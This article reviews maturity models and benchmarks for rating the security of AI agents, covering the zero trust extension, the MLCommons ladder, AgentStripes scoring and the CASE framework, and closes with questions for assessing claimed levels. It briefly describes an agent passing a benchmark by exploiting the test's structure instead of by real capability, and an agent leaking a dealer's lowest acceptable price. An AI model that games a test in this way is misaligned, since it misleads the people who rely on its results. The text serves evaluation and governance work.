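Experts can find gaps in a model before anyone uses it. *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) extends a zero trust model from the US cyber security agency CISA. Under zero trust, being inside the company's network does not automatically give a user or program access. The CISA model mainly covers access, and the extension adds what an agent does once it has access. The extended model grades an organisation on four levels in each of five areas.

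Eleven security experts met monthly six times, for about two hours each, to review drafts. They reached agreement by discussion, without votes or ratings. This is a reasonable way to find missing or overlapping requirements, but it doesn't show whether two assessors would give the same organisation the same levels. The criteria also leave each organisation to define terms such as "real time", so assessors could easily disagree.

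Mok and colleagues then compared the model with 38 cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CISA's model had no directly relevant control for 59.7% of the attack stages. With the extension, 84.4% of the stages had one. These figures measure whether the model lists a relevant control, not whether an organisation had it in place or whether it would have stopped the attack. According to Naik and colleagues, no organisation had yet applied the model.

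### Benchmarks for specific tasks

The MLCommons ladder comes closest to measuring failures, because its levels depend on what an agent does in tests of a particular task. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) examines research benchmarks for airline booking, retail orders, mobile phone support and running a vending machine. In the retail benchmark, which resembles the refund agent's job, the agent being tested helps simulated customers of a shop with 1,000 orders and must follow rules, such as allowing only one return or change per order.

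For every task except the vending machine, an agent had to succeed four times in a row. This is much stricter than requiring one success. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will succeed four times in a row only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

As of December 2025, no agent had clearly done well enough on any of the four tasks to move beyond R0, the research level. Agents came closest on the vending machine task. Models have improved considerably since then, so these results are a poor guide to current agents.

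McGregor and colleagues also explain why passing a research benchmark doesn't prove that an agent is capable. A benchmark that no agent can pass is good evidence that the task is still too hard, but an agent may pass by exploiting the structure of the test. In their fictional example, a shop-inventory agent scores well on a benchmark its developers tuned it for, then fails an independent test of the same task. MLCommons plans to build such independent tests for R1 and above, share only some of their details and refresh them with new data. Until those tests produce results, nobody can check whether agents at R4 fail less often than agents at R2.

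### Paperwork and averages

Critics of self-assessment argue that it rewards paperwork, and the AgentStripes results support this criticism. Of the 22 agents that passed the basic requirements, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. A fully documented control rated 3 earns a credit of 0.50, while an adequate control that the assessor can see in the code earns 0.47. A developer could therefore gain points by describing a control that doesn't exist.

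Documentation still has some value, because an assessor can't compare an agent with a limit that nobody wrote down. A maturity model can also require better evidence. When Naik and colleagues recalculated the 30 levels, requiring code evidence for every gate capability except the documented purpose, 12 of them fell. Evidence from runs is even stronger, but a developer could fabricate it, so the assessor should rerun a random sample.

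Averages can also hide a fatal weakness. In *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, the weakest of four areas receives most of the weight in the total. Suppose a company scores 4, 4, 4 and 1. Its average is 3.25, which looks respectable. If the weakest score has 60% of the weight and the average has the rest, the total falls to 1.9. (The 60% is only an illustration.)

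This is better than a plain average, but strength elsewhere can still raise a weighted total, so a gate is safer for a control that an agent can't do without. Gates can also make a level depend on one threshold, as 13 levels did. Telukunta and colleagues also criticise existing models in general for averaging, which isn't entirely fair. Microsoft advises against combining the scores in its adoption model, and Mok and colleagues leave out a total because it could hide dangerous combinations.

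### Controls that don't fit the agent

A company can follow every step of a maturity model and still have the wrong controls. Telukunta and colleagues call most existing models "process maturity models" because these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. They argue that a model should first assess whether each activity suits the problem. They distinguish four problems: controlling one agent, controlling a group of agents that affect each other, supervising agents with people, and operating a large fleet.

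For example, a limit that keeps one agent stable may not stop 200 agents from spreading an error through shared notes. An approval board may work well for five agents and be unable to keep up with 500. The paper bases the point about approval boards on the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics under which a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it must handle. People therefore need tools that filter or group the agents' actions, or they will approve actions they can't properly review.

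The supporting evidence comes from public sources. Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of documented failures of production agents involved more than one of the four problems, and that none of 22 tools fully covered the behaviour of groups of agents. All 35 deployments they scored fell into the lowest band of their own maturity model.

That last result is a problem for the model as a measure, because nobody can test whether higher bands go with fewer failures if every deployment is in the same band. Companies also rarely publish all their controls, so some of these deployments may be better governed than they appear. The criticism of process models is still convincing for a company whose agents share memory or give each other work, but it matters less for one refund agent with three tools.

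A fixed model can also require controls that an agent doesn't need. AgentStripes assumes an agent that acts on the outside world. When Naik and colleagues treated the agents as read-only and recalculated their levels without the requirements for controlling consequential actions and isolating code, 10 of the 30 rose from one stripe to two.

An agent's level also depends on its settings. Six of the seven software frameworks in the sample failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard was off by default. A company that turns the safeguard on should assess its own configuration instead of adopting the published result.

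A model's requirements can vary by action. Mok and colleagues rate an action on seven factors, including reversibility, autonomy and the scope of its impact, and normally treat it as high-risk if at least two are high. An automatic $20 refund would probably rate high for autonomy and for being hard to reverse, despite the small loss. It would then need extra controls, which could include the retailer's payment cap. The rule is a useful starting point, but Mok and colleagues describe the threshold of two as an operational choice, not a measured risk.

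### Labels that outlast their evidence

People may trust a label in situations that nobody assessed. A supplier might advertise "two stripes" after changing its agent, or a buyer might treat a good result for order enquiries as permission to make payments.

Stricter reporting can reduce this risk. Naik and colleagues require a report to include, alongside the number of stripes, the range of possible levels, the strength of the evidence, the date and who carried out the assessment. The result applies only to the assessed version, and anyone who wants to reuse it after a year must repeat the assessment.

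Each result on the MLCommons ladder applies to a particular task. In another fictional example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent can negotiate car sales and stays within that task, but might reveal the lowest price the dealer would accept. This result would help a dealer decide whether to try the agent, but wouldn't help a shop that needs an agent to order stock.

These rules help only if buyers read more than the headline number. A hurried reader will probably remember the number and forget the range, so whoever approves a deployment should ask for the full report.

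### Questions for anyone who claims a level

1. **What exactly has this level, and on whose scale?** The answer should name one version of one agent, its task and the edition of the model. A level for the supplier's whole company isn't enough.
2. **What evidence did the assessor see, and who selected it?** For a refund agent, it should include the payment limits, the approval step and the account's real permissions.
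3. **Did a second assessor reach the same level after gathering evidence separately?** Ask how many agents they compared and for the kappa, since a high percentage may be due to chance.
4. **Which requirement has the weakest result?** Ask to see that result before the total, along with the evidence behind it.
5. **What could nobody check?** An unchecked requirement isn't a pass. The supplier should give the highest and lowest levels the agent might deserve.
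6. **Would a slightly different threshold change the level?** If so, ask why the model's publisher chose that threshold.
7. **Have agents at higher levels failed less often or less seriously?** Look for comparisons of similar agents under the same tests, or for incident records. A simulation or the approval of experts doesn't answer this question.
8. **Which of our risks does the model leave out?** A model for single agents may not cover agents that share memory, for example.
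9. **What has changed since the assessment?** A new model, tool, permission or task calls for a new assessment.
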